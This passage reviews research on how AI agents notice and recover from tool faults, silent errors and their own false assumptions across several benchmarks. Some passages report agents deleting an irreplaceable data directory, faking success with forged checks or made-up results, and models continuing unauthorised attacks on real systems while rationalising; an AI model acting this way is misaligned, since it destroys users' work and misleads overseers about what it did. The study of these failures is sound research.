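The first column varies little, since a retry works equally well in all four types of task. In the second column, recovery is much higher where another tool can do the same job. Claude's recovery rate was 29 points lower for permanent faults than for temporary ones in the substitute tasks, and 63 points lower in the detour tasks. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the drops were 16 and 54 points. In both types of task the agent received an error message and could still complete the task, so the main difference was how much replanning it had to do.

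Stopping and rerouting are also different skills, and a single figure for "permanent faults" combines them. GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 85.7 percent of explicit permanent faults on single chains, where the right response is to stop. In the detour tasks, where it should have changed route, it did so only 5.2 percent of the time. Claude's weakness was almost the reverse, since it correctly stopped on only about a quarter of the single chains.

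These results are also evidence against always ranking an error message above a fault's difficulty as a predictor of recovery. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered about as often from easy faults without a message (55.0 percent of silent transient faults) as from hard faults with one (53.1 percent of explicit permanent faults). Claude recovered more often from silent faults in the substitute tasks than from explicit permanent faults in the detour tasks, but that comparison involves different tasks as well as different faults. The average effect of permanence would probably have been much smaller if Zhu and colleagues had used only tasks with a direct substitute.

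### Task success without the warning

Recovery is an intermediate result, and the warning prompt may make agents unusually suspicious. Zhu and colleagues also report how often agents completed the task under a standard prompt with no mention of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 77.00 percent of tasks with no fault. Its success rate fell to 49.00 percent with an explicit transient fault, 27.00 percent with an explicit permanent one, 5.75 percent with a silent transient one and 6.00 percent with a silent permanent one. (Correctly abandoning an impossible task counts as success.)

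The interaction is even stronger in these figures. Permanence lowered performance by 22 points when the fault was visible and not at all when it was silent. A single retry would have solved the silent transient faults, yet Claude did no better on them than on silent faults that no retry could solve. Claude also lost 28 points on explicit transient faults, even though the error message often described the problem as temporary. In one such run, an agent called a date converter once, received an error and abandoned it, leaving the rest of the task undone.

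### Model size

Recovery doesn't seem to improve as fast as general ability. Zhu and colleagues plotted results for the six models with publicly available weights against total parameter count. For each tenfold increase in size, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 percentage points and recovery by 4.88.

Six models from four families provide only weak evidence of a trend. The two Qwen3.5 models, which differ in size by a factor of eleven, succeeded in 41.5 and 42.0 percent of fault-free tasks under the standard prompt. The slope therefore comes largely from differences between families, which also differ in training. The recovery figure also averages over all four kinds of fault, and most of these models recovered from few silent faults of either kind. The result supports the claim that recovery is partly a separate skill more strongly than the claim that scale will not improve it.

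### A larger set of tools

ToolMaze gives the agent a short task and a small set of routes. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested similar faults in longer tasks, where the agent has to discover its tools as it goes. The benchmark has 327 tasks and 1,665 tools, all set in the records of a retail business. In one task, an accounting team has only the identifier of a delivery attempt and needs the account that paid for the purchase. One valid solution goes from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, a return request, the review of that return, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and finally the account. The agent searches for tools by describing the information it has or wants. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

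To disrupt a task, the researchers select tools on valid routes and replace them in the search results with faulty ones. They always leave at least one route open, and every model faces the same replacements. There are three kinds:

- An *explicit* block looks like the original tool but returns an error message.
- An *implicit* block looks the same but returns an impossible or irrelevant value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.
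- A *misleading* block works correctly but does a different job, which its description states.

Liu and colleagues compared the three while blocking the same tools and leaving only one route open. All four models in this comparison, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, were least accurate with implicit blocks. The open route was the same in each condition, so the difference can't come from a harder repair. This result agrees with ToolMaze that a signal helps.

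In a further analysis, each blocked tool had one replacement of each kind. After an implicit block, agents passed the false value to a later tool in 42.2 percent of cases. The rate was 55.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 percent for Llama. Agents never passed on an error message as if it were a value.

The contrast between 42.2 percent and zero overstates the effect of the message itself, because an explicit block also leaves the agent with no value to pass on. Kaynar and colleagues separated these two effects by including a condition with an empty result, but PlanBench-XL has no such condition. The contrast is also smaller across all tool calls, where the environment rejected 12.0 percent for using a value from an unreliable tool when the blocks were implicit and 9.7 percent when they were explicit. The explicit figure isn't zero, presumably because the benchmark includes other unreliable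 tools in every condition.

In one run, GPT-5.4 encountered both kinds of fault in a row. It had reached the payment method and needed the account number. The first tool returned an error saying that the endpoint was temporarily unavailable, so the agent sensibly tried a variant of the same tool. The variant returned "aaabbbundefined", which looks obviously broken to a human reader, but GPT-5.4 stopped searching and gave it to the user as the account number.

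Error messages also didn't always make agents abandon a dead end. After an explicit block, agents sometimes avoided the false value but kept the plan that depended on it, searching for tools that would use the information the failed call was supposed to provide.

### Longer ways around a fault

PlanBench-XL also varies the length of the route an agent must take to recover. In one condition the blocks left only the shortest valid route open, and in another only the longest. All the models tested did much worse with the longest. GPT-5.4 got 51.90 percent of tasks right without blocks, around 30 percent under standard blocking and 11.36 percent when only the longest route remained.

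This resembles the effect of a detour in ToolMaze, but it is weaker evidence about recovery because longer tasks are harder even when nothing goes wrong. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest solution got longer in the unblocked tasks too, so some of GPT-5.4's drop would remain if it had started on the long route with no fault to recover from. Liu and colleagues didn't test each kind of block at each route length, so their results can't show whether length matters less after a silent fault, as permanence does in ToolMaze.

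Part of the agents' difficulty was choosing among tools they had already found. In failed runs under blocking, agents had already found at least one useful tool in 71.1 percent of the cases where they made a call that brought them no closer to the answer. They favoured tools from their most recent searches, but the useful ones had often appeared earlier. In the unblocked runs too, agents commonly made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. This pattern accounted for 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures.

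Giving agents more time helped little. In another test, whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers added a message telling it to keep exploring, up to five times per run. Most models gained less than five percentage points. The message implied that the agent wasn't finished, but didn't indicate which step had gone wrong or which route was still open.

### Difficulty is not harm

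The two benchmarks support the claim about signals and contradict the claim about severity, if severity means difficulty of repair. A signal matters most when the remedy is simple. Once a fault is visible, the outcome depends heavily on whether the agent can retry, switch tools or work out a new route. Difficulty matters less among silent faults because most agents never begin a repair.

Neither benchmark tests whether agents take more care when an error could do more damage. ToolMaze includes tools that send emails and book flights, and some of its faults corrupt cryptocurrency prices while others corrupt thermostat readings. But the researchers didn't grade the faults by their consequences, and the recovery rate counts them all equally. Whether a fault is permanent doesn't show how severe it is, since a permanently unavailable weather service may inconvenience nobody, while a single false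 account number may send money to the wrong person.

The accuracy score in PlanBench-XL also doesn't measure harm. In 80.6 percent of its failures under blocking, excluding formatting errors, GPT-5.4 told the user that it couldn't determine the answer. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 71.7 percent of its failures. An accountant could do more damage with Llama's answers, but the score counts both kinds of failure as incorrect. To test the effect of harm, an experimenter would have to keep the false value, the signal and the available remedies the same and change only what depends on the result. For example, the same wrong account number could go into a draft note in one condition and a bank transfer in the other.

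## Whether larger or more harmful errors are repaired more often

Agents might be more likely to correct larger or more harmful errors, apart from any effect of how hard the errors are to repair. Size is easier to study than harm because an experimenter can corrupt a value by a chosen amount and count how often models reject it.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) generated 300 equations with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave a language model each equation along with a calculator's output. A faulty output had a replaced digit, a shift in magnitude or a flipped sign, so a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. The calculator never gave an error message.

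The five models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. GPT-3.5 solved 85.3 percent of the equations by itself with its best prompt, but only 22.7 percent when given the faulty calculator's output. Gemini 1.5 dropped from 90.3 to 83.7 percent. The models did better when they only had to accept or reject an output. Their accuracy ranged from 62 percent for Command-R to 92 percent for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on an even mix of right and wrong outputs, with no hint that the calculator might fail.

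Sun and colleagues measured the size of an error both as the numerical difference between the wrong and right answers and as the number of characters that differ between them. If the right answer is 123, then −123 is off by 246 but differs by one character, while 119 is off by 4 but differs by two. Models rejected wrong answers more often when more characters differed, but not when the numerical difference was larger.

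The kind of corruption also mattered. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 most readily rejected flipped signs, GPT-3.5 and Command-R shifts in magnitude, and Command-R+ wrong last digits. Most models found a wrong last digit easier to spot than a wrong digit elsewhere, although it makes the smallest numerical difference, probably because some features of an answer are easy to check. For example, the answer to 9 × (20 + 7), which is 243, must be positive, and it must end in 3 because 9 × 7 is 63. A wrong answer of 248 is off by only 5 but has an impossible last digit, while 213 is off by 30 and passes both checks.

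These results don't rule out an effect of error size on rejection. The researchers measured size as the absolute difference from the correct answer, so an error of 100 counts the same whether the answer is 120 or a million. All five models became much worse at rejecting wrong answers when the correct answer exceeded a million, and in numbers that large one wrong digit can change the answer by hundreds of thousands. Many of the largest errors therefore occurred in the hardest problems, and relative size might have predicted rejection better. The models also caught more errors in equations they could solve without help, which suggests that they were comparing the output with their own expectation.

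### Mistakes in a simulated household

Sun and colleagues also tested more natural errors in ALFRED, a simulated home where a robot follows instructions such as putting a cooked apple in the sink. The robot relies on an object detector, which lists what the camera shows, and a planner, which proposes the next movement. Both sometimes fail without warning. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject the detector's and planner's outputs.

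The researchers defined severity by its effect on the task. Let o be the tool's output, o* the correct output and d the distance between them. Let s be the task score and ŷ the final result. An error is critical if it exceeds a threshold ε, beyond which performance suffers:

d(o, o*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o*)

Mistaking a tomato for an apple is critical if a robot has to fetch the tomato, but a mistake about a loaf of bread in the same picture may not matter. The right response was to reject an output only if it was wrong about an object the task required.

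In a small sample of 214 detector outputs, Sun and colleagues found that models judged outputs more accurately when the detector had made more mistakes. But the models also rejected many outputs whose mistakes were harmless, and their accuracy was extremely low on outputs with no mistakes. Part of the trend could therefore come from a general tendency to reject outputs, since rejection is more often correct when an output contains many mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can detect the detector's mistakes but do not reliably separate critical ones from tolerable ones.

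For the planner, the available clues mattered more than how simple the action was. The models judged a step forward less accurately than most actions on objects, because they could tell only from the layout of the room that the step would fail.

### Silent errors in online shopping

*RITE*, from October 2026, tests ten much newer models on nine automated workflows that a company uses for online sales, such as recommending products or summarising a live sales broadcast. At each of 167 points where a value could go wrong, an agent takes over with the correct value, a plausible false one or an explicit failure. The agent can repair every error by calling the original tool again, which returns the correct value. Depending on the model, agents completed 72 to 83 percent of the tasks with the correct value, 51 to 56 percent after an explicit failure and 28 to 40 percent after a plausible false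 value.

There were six types of silent error. To measure each error's effect on the task, a language model judged whether the false value would change the business decision that followed, such as which product to recommend.

| False value | Cases | Changes the decision | Noticed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 100.0% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 95.0% | 12.1% | 19.9% |
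| Wrong attribute of the right person or thing | 35 | 94.3% | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| Similar wording with a different meaning | 40 | 92.5% | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| Similar but wrong person or thing | 23 | 82.6% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | 32 | 65.6% | 34.2% | 22.4% |

Agents were worst at noticing the errors most likely to change the decision. A category that was too broad or too narrow changed the decision every time, but agents noticed only one in ten of these errors. They noticed shifted numbers most often, although a third of these did not change the decision. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both clear a 60-second threshold. Across the six error types, the rank correlation between how often an error changed the decision and how often agents noticed it is −0.83, though six types are too few to establish a general rule.

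*RITE* suggests that an agent can check a wrong number against the tool's response, while a wrong category looks odd only in context. In one run, the researchers changed the category of an article the user had read from "Finance, Stocks" to "Pet, Cat". The request mentioned the user's interest in news about CATL, a battery maker, and in earning extra income with AI. But GLM-5.2 took the false category as evidence of an interest in pets, found no finance videos in the user's history and treated their absence as confirmation. It recommended cat food and litter. The new category was far in meaning from the original, but the false record was well formed and looked ordinary on its own.

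Comparing types of error can't isolate the effect of size, because a wrong category and a wrong number have no common scale. The benchmark also excludes implausible values and treats an impossible number as an explicit failure, so it leaves out the deviations most likely to be noticed.

The results allow a rough test of whether an error's effect on the task predicts its repair. Agents kept 41.6 percent of their normal success rate across all 167 errors, and 40.8 percent across the 146 that would change the decision. These figures are necessarily close because the consequential errors make up 87 percent of the total. Weighting by the number of errors gives an estimate of about 47 percent for the other 21. By this estimate, agents handled consequential errors no better than harmless ones, and perhaps slightly worse.

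Agents that noticed an error often still failed the task. They completed 65.5 percent of tasks when they called the original tool again and 38.7 percent when they didn't. The researchers then had three models consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but success rose only modestly for two of them and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

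Agents noticed 26.4 percent of errors early in a workflow and 17.5 percent of those in the middle, but they completed fewer tasks after early errors (30.9 percent, versus 38.4 percent after middle ones). An early false value can affect more later steps.

### Size as a signal

Size may raise the chance of repair only by raising detectability, because a very large deviation can look absurd.

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop. The correct price of an item is $50, but a tool returns a lower one. The shop will sell 1,000 of the items before anyone else checks the price, and if the agent notices the error, it corrects the price before the first sale. The chances of noticing in this table are invented:

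| Price returned | Size of error | Loss if unnoticed | Chance of noticing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48.50 | 3 percent | $1,500 | 5% | $1,425 |
| $30.00 | 40 percent | $20,000 | 15% | $17,000 |
| $0.05 | factor of 1,000 | $49,950 | 99% | about $500 |

The largest error would cost the most if it went through, but it has the lowest expected loss because almost any agent would question a price of five cents. The 40 percent error has the highest expected loss because it is expensive and harder to notice, since $30 is an ordinary price for many goods.

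Someone who recorded only size and repair in this shop would conclude that agents repair severe errors far more often. To separate size from detectability, an experimenter could keep the error at 40 percent and add an invoice with the correct price to the run. The potential loss would stay the same, but the agent would now have evidence against the wrong price. If its chance of noticing rose to 80 percent, the expected loss would fall to $4,000. A second test could vary size instead, comparing errors of 3 and 40 percent when the agent has nothing to check either price against. If the agent repaired both equally often, size would have no effect of its own.

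Evidence from outside agent benchmarks also suggests that plausible errors are the most persuasive. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents that contradicted facts the models had already shown they knew. The models were best at resisting false documents from one older benchmark, apparently because its claims were openly counterfactual. They adopted false answers most often from realistic documents about psychology, and also flagged conflicts least often in those documents.

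A similar contrast appears in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), where experts classified the errors of agents that set up physics simulations. In a task on lithium-ion movement, all five runs of the baseline system contained silent errors and would have returned plausible but wrong results. In a task on depositing copper, the runs with stronger models had two errors that would crash the simulation and no silent ones. A crash is more severe in that it leaves no complete data, but it gives the agent a chance to recover.

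Agents sometimes miss even absurd errors. GPT-5.4, for example, accepted "aaabbbundefined" as an account number. An agent that doesn't know the usual range of a value can also miss an error by a factor of 1,000, such as one caused by a table that mixes grams with kilograms.

### Destructive actions in successful runs

An error's harm is harder to study than its size because most benchmarks check only whether the agent completed the task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman and colleagues audited their runs for unsafe actions, including the runs that had passed. A keyword search picked out candidates, and a language model then read the whole run and judged whether each action was necessary and reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk.

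The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, including 19 overwritten files, 17 deletions of data and 13 cases of database damage. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97 percent of cases. Few successful runs included an irreversible destructive action, and the two judges' counts of such runs ranged from 3 to 14.

In one of these runs, the agent was building a project when it got the error "No space left on device". It deleted the largest directory it could find and completed the task. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The agent dealt with the full disk but never questioned its assumption that the directory was dispensable, which had produced no error message.

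Other agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would expose them. In one run that passed, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Fabrication may not be an error in the usual sense, since the agent may have known the result was false.

The audit suggests that potential harm did little to make these agents pause, but it can't show how often potential harm does make agents pause. It covers only actions agents took, so it would miss an agent that recognised the danger and left the directory alone. It also doesn't compare harmful mistakes with harmless ones.

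Rahman and colleagues labelled a step wrong only if it led the task away from a solution, and 54 percent of the unsafe actions were in steps labelled correct. Their recovery rates for ordinary mistakes therefore leave out many of the most damaging actions.

### A false assumption with high stakes

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The stakes of assuming that the systems were simulated were therefore very high, because actions that are safe in a simulation can harm third parties when the systems are real.

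One model encountered plenty of evidence that the system was real, contrary to the assumption. Anthropic showed each tool output from the model's run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way at only about 1 percent of its steps.

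Anthropic also replayed parts of this run with altered evidence, changing how visible the error was while keeping the stakes the same. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change its actions. Adding an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

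Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A third model eventually realised that its environment was real and stopped, but it continued in most replays from the same run.

These cases may not be honest mistakes. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe they were attacking simulated targets, but later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also found weak signs that some of what one model wrote did not match its internal state. If the stated belief was partly a rationalisation, the run shows more about how agents justify a course of action than about how they correct false beliefs.

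### Errors that cannot be undone

An agent may be unable to repair an error even if it notices at once. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its beliefs and accumulated information, and the changes it has made to the outside world. Cutting the agent's context back to an earlier point always restores its earlier beliefs and information, but only some of the changes to the outside world are reversible. If the agent that deleted the experiment had corrected its belief about the directory a second later, the data would still have been gone.

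*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. The deleted experiment had no surviving record. An agent that removes its own access rights may know exactly what they were but still need an administrator to reinstate them. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer, it may be able to delete the message, but the customer may already have read it.

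Some errors become harder to undo as time passes. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when another person edits a file after the agent has changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the procedure could not resolve overlapping edits by itself. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) states that an irreversible action at the start of a task can limit which corrections remain possible later.

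Irreversibility therefore limits how many errors agents can repair. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, 75 percent of the 65 unsafe actions were irreversible, so agents could have undone only about 16 even if they had noticed every one immediately afterwards. To prevent the rest, they would have had to notice the danger before acting.

Agents may repair large errors more often because they look absurd, and harmful errors less often because nobody can undo them. Neither pattern would show that agents take more or less care when the stakes are higher.

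Irreversibility is distinct from harm. Deleting a temporary file may be irreversible but harmless, while a mistaken payment can cause serious trouble even if it is later refunded. Irreversibility also differs from the permanent faults in ToolMaze, which often left the agent another way to reach its goal.

### Experiments that vary the stakes

No experiment has turned up that varies only the stakes of an error and measures whether agents repair it.

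The closest evidence comes from another part of the work by Luo and colleagues. They selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that all five models reliably answered correctly. For each question, they wrote a document that supported a wrong answer and placed it in either a low-stakes request, such as updating a personal blog, or a high-stakes one, such as drafting an official leaflet. They expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less often and flag the false claim more often when the stakes were higher, when the document looked more credible and when the subject was health rather than economics.

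None of the five models followed the expected pattern in every comparison, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 complied more often and, when it did, corrected the false claim at the highest rate. Stakes may still have had an effect, because a model could also depart from the expected pattern on credibility or subject. The experiment also covers only a single reply to a false document supplied by a user. A refusal may prevent harm, but it doesn't show that an agent would find and remove its own error during a task.

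*ContextAdapt* (2026) varied the stakes in matched scenarios about honesty and confidentiality. Overall, models responded appropriately in 93.7 percent of high-stakes cases and 83.4 percent of low-stakes ones, but the effect sometimes reversed. In one group of scenarios, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30.0 percent. This was apparently because models became more willing to disclose information as the situation seemed more serious.

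## Why agents' own wrong assumptions persist

In most of the experiments so far, researchers made a tool fail, so they knew exactly where the error was. Agents also make their own errors, which researchers can find only by reading the run afterwards. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each run in three agent frameworks, which pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels.

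### When an error becomes visible

In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators marked up to three steps:

- The *decisive error* is the one that determined the eventual failure. It need not be the first error in the run. The median was step 7.
- The *loss of recoverability* is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median was around step 12.
- The *first observable sign* is the first output to show that something had gone wrong. The median was around step 16.

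The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came in about the first quarter.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output to mean the command had worked, and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The annotators judged that the error became unrecoverable at step 6. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the version-control program reported an error because the folder was not a repository.

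A sign that appeared after a run became unrecoverable cannot have led to a repair, but this is partly true by definition, because all these runs failed and the annotators decided in hindsight when recovery was no longer possible. Zhao and colleagues call the errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning that nobody saw the agent recover. At step 23, for example, GPT-5 might still have saved the task by moving the finished files into the repository. The timestamps therefore show that agents did not use late signs, but not whether they could have.

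The error signal sometimes appeared while the run was still recoverable, and the agent could then fail despite the warning. About 28 percent of failed runs never received a signal, so the median of step 16 for the signal's appearance excludes them. In 39.1 percent of failed runs, the agent lost its chance to recover at the same step as the decisive error, while in 239 runs it had more than ten steps to make a repair. The median gap between the decisive error and the loss of that chance was one step. The median steps for the two events are five apart because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

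### False premises

The annotators also assigned each decisive error a cause:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (false premise) | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a sound approach but executing it badly | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
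| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues group the false premises with neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature action as "epistemic" errors, in which the agent misused information that was available. These errors make up 57.9 percent of the total, ranging from 44 to 80 percent across the 21 combinations of model and framework. In some cases the agent would have had to look for the information. GPT-5, for example, would have had to run another command to learn which folder it was in.

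An error message can lead an agent to a false assumption. In another run, Gemini had to create a shared folder at a particular location. It used sudo, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo, then tried to use sudo to add a group of users, and produced the same message. The second half of that command could run only if the first half succeeded, so the folder must have existed. The agent still moved the work elsewhere, set all the access rules on the wrong folder, and finished by checking that folder, where every rule was in place.

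Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already become unrecoverable. Given only the name of the task, the monitor caught 18.2 percent of the runs that had. Given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 28.8 percent. The requirements made little difference for obstacles in the environment, where the rate rose from 38 to 42 percent, because the agent's behaviour already revealed them. They helped more with false premises, where the rate rose from 15 to 32 percent, and neglected requirements, where it rose from 3 to 22 percent. These errors can look like ordinary work to a monitor that hasn't been told, for example, which folder a site belongs in.

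Unlike the monitor, agents know the requirements from the start. But even when given the requirements, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the false premises. It had not made the earlier decisions itself, so its misses suggest that many of these errors were hard to detect from the run alone. The agent could also run commands to check a suspected error, which the monitor could not do.

### What successful recoveries had in common

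In 71 percent of the 610 successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. These recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts, though a quick recovery may only mean that the error was easy. In 24 percent of the failed runs, the agent realised that something was wrong after the run could no longer be recovered, but it mostly worked on the wrong cause.

Error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 percent of the successful runs, but in only 37 percent of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an agent's response to a signal matters more for recovery than whether it receives one. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond. In a typical failed run, recovery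 became impossible around step 12, often before any signal had appeared.

### How later work builds on an assumption

An unnoticed assumption becomes harder to remove as the agent adds work that depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 280 sequences of 20 programming requests from the histories of real projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code the previous one had left. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results. Depending on the model, agents completed 66 to 84 percent of individual requests, but on average they completed 51 percent of the sequences.

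Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same request on the original developers' code, to account for some requests being harder than others. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code containing an earlier unnoticed mistake than on the developers' code. When their earlier code had passed all the tests, the difference was only about one point. The extra failures therefore came almost entirely from the mistake rather than from working with AI-written code. Agents later repaired only 14 to 33 percent of test failures.

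The assumption stayed in the files, and the agent in the next conversation took it for part of the project. The agents could not have been defending something they remembered writing, because every conversation started with no memory of earlier ones.

In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *FeatureArc* (2026), an agent extends a single software feature over two to ten stages in the same conversation. Ten agents implemented the new behaviour correctly in 70.2 percent of stages that followed a success and 22.6 percent of those that followed a failure. The gap remained when the researchers compared agents on the same stage (72.6 and 29.0 percent). The earlier error doesn't explain the whole gap, because weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage. But annotators traced 72.9 percent of failed later stages at least partly to a defect left by an earlier stage.

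Agents did not recognise the earlier error in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. They recognised it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The errors they recognised may have been unusually easy to notice, but the figures suggest that errors went unrepaired far more often because agents missed them than because agents did not fix an error they had noticed.

Wrong assumptions can last even longer in agents that keep notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learn by writing memory files as they explore a world of blocks. One agent wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Because the experiment changed only the notes, it is good evidence that the written belief had kept the towers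 shorter.

Agents don't always give up a belief when new observations contradict it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) asked agents in simulated environments about a fact before they acted, after they acted but before they saw the result, and after they saw it. The agents were undecided at first, formed a strong but wrong belief after acting, and moved only slightly towards the truth after seeing the result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long tasks, where agents treat intermediate results as confirmation of an early assumption. This may help explain why, in the 68 failed runs where Wang, Wen and colleagues found contradicting evidence, agents acted on it in only 7.

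### From false claims to wrong patches

Many models write out their reasoning, so researchers can look for wrong assumptions directly. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 400 runs in which four open-weight reasoning models tried to fix problems in real software. A language model extracted the checkable claims about the task or the existing code, about 191 per run, and an AI agent compared each one with the original files, the task description and the documentation. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that at least 9.6 percent of the claims were false.

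Claims about what the task required were false 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7 percent for claims that a particular fix would work. Only 11.3 percent of the confirmed false claims referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a misremembered function name, a mistake that often causes an error message as soon as the program runs. More than half misdescribed what a real object does, which can leave a program running normally.

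In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a program reject invalid settings for a data store. It wrote a function to check the settings and claimed the program would call it automatically. The program checks only the top level of its settings, so it never called the function. Nothing crashed, and the program went on accepting invalid settings.

Most false claims did no damage. Of the runs that solved the task, 96.7 percent contained false claims, but the agent corrected them later or its solution didn't rely on them. To find the claims that mattered, the researchers worked out how to repair each of the 188 failed patches (sets of code changes the agents submitted), then searched the agents' reasoning for false claims linked to the defects. They found at least one for 127 of the patches, or 67.6 percent. Only about one in 26 false claims in failed runs was linked to a defect in this way, so a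 reviewer with a list of every false claim would still have to work out which ones mattered.

The researchers then replayed each failed run up to the moment of submission and added a message correcting one key claim. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays (89.0 percent), but only 21 replays solved the whole task, partly because other defects remained. This shows that the agents were able to fix the linked defects. Wang, Huang and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but a message that explains exactly what is wrong might prompt the same fix even if the claim had merely accompanied the defect. The experiment had no comparison message to rule that out.

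### Tests that share the assumption

Programmers rely on tests to catch wrong assumptions, and agents write their own tests. A test compares what the program does with an expected result. If the same wrong assumption shaped both the program and the expected result, the test passes.

In one run from the faulty-claims study, for example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was working on NodeBB, a program for running online forums, and had to stop ordinary users from adding certain reserved tags to their posts. On whether the check should be case-sensitive, it wrote "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so if "locked" is reserved, an ordinary user can type "LOCKED", pass the agent's check, and end up with the reserved tag.

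Suppose the agent now writes three tests based on the same understanding. The tests are invented, but the code behaves as the real patch does.

| An ordinary user types | Agent's test expects | Agent's code | Test result | Tag stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holiday | accept | accepts | pass | holiday |
| locked | refuse | refuses | pass | none |
| LOCKED | accept | accepts | pass | locked |

The third test uses the input that gets past the protection, and it passes because its expected result is wrong. It also makes a later repair less likely, since an agent that corrected the code would see the test fail. Removing the third test wouldn't reveal the error, because the other two would still pass. To expose it, a test would have to check the tag NodeBB stored against the reserved list. The benchmark's own hidden tests missed this defect too.

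Other evidence suggests that this problem is common. In *FeatureArc*, 73.8 percent of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, but only 52.7 percent of those stages implemented the new behaviour correctly. The rate for all stages was 50.4 percent, so a pass was almost no evidence that the new behaviour was correct. The rate of correct implementation fell to 24.5 percent after a failed stage.

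Broader testing helped only a little. Wang, Wu and colleagues looked at 239 stages that failed although the agent had started from sound code, tested every acceptance criterion and seen its tests pass. The agent had used wrong logic or misread the specification in 54.4 percent of them, and had missed a case or left something unfinished in 24.3 percent. The passing tests gave the agent no sign of these errors, but the researchers checked 60 of the stages and found that the information needed to find the error was available in all of them. The specifications stated the first failed expectation outright in 34 and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

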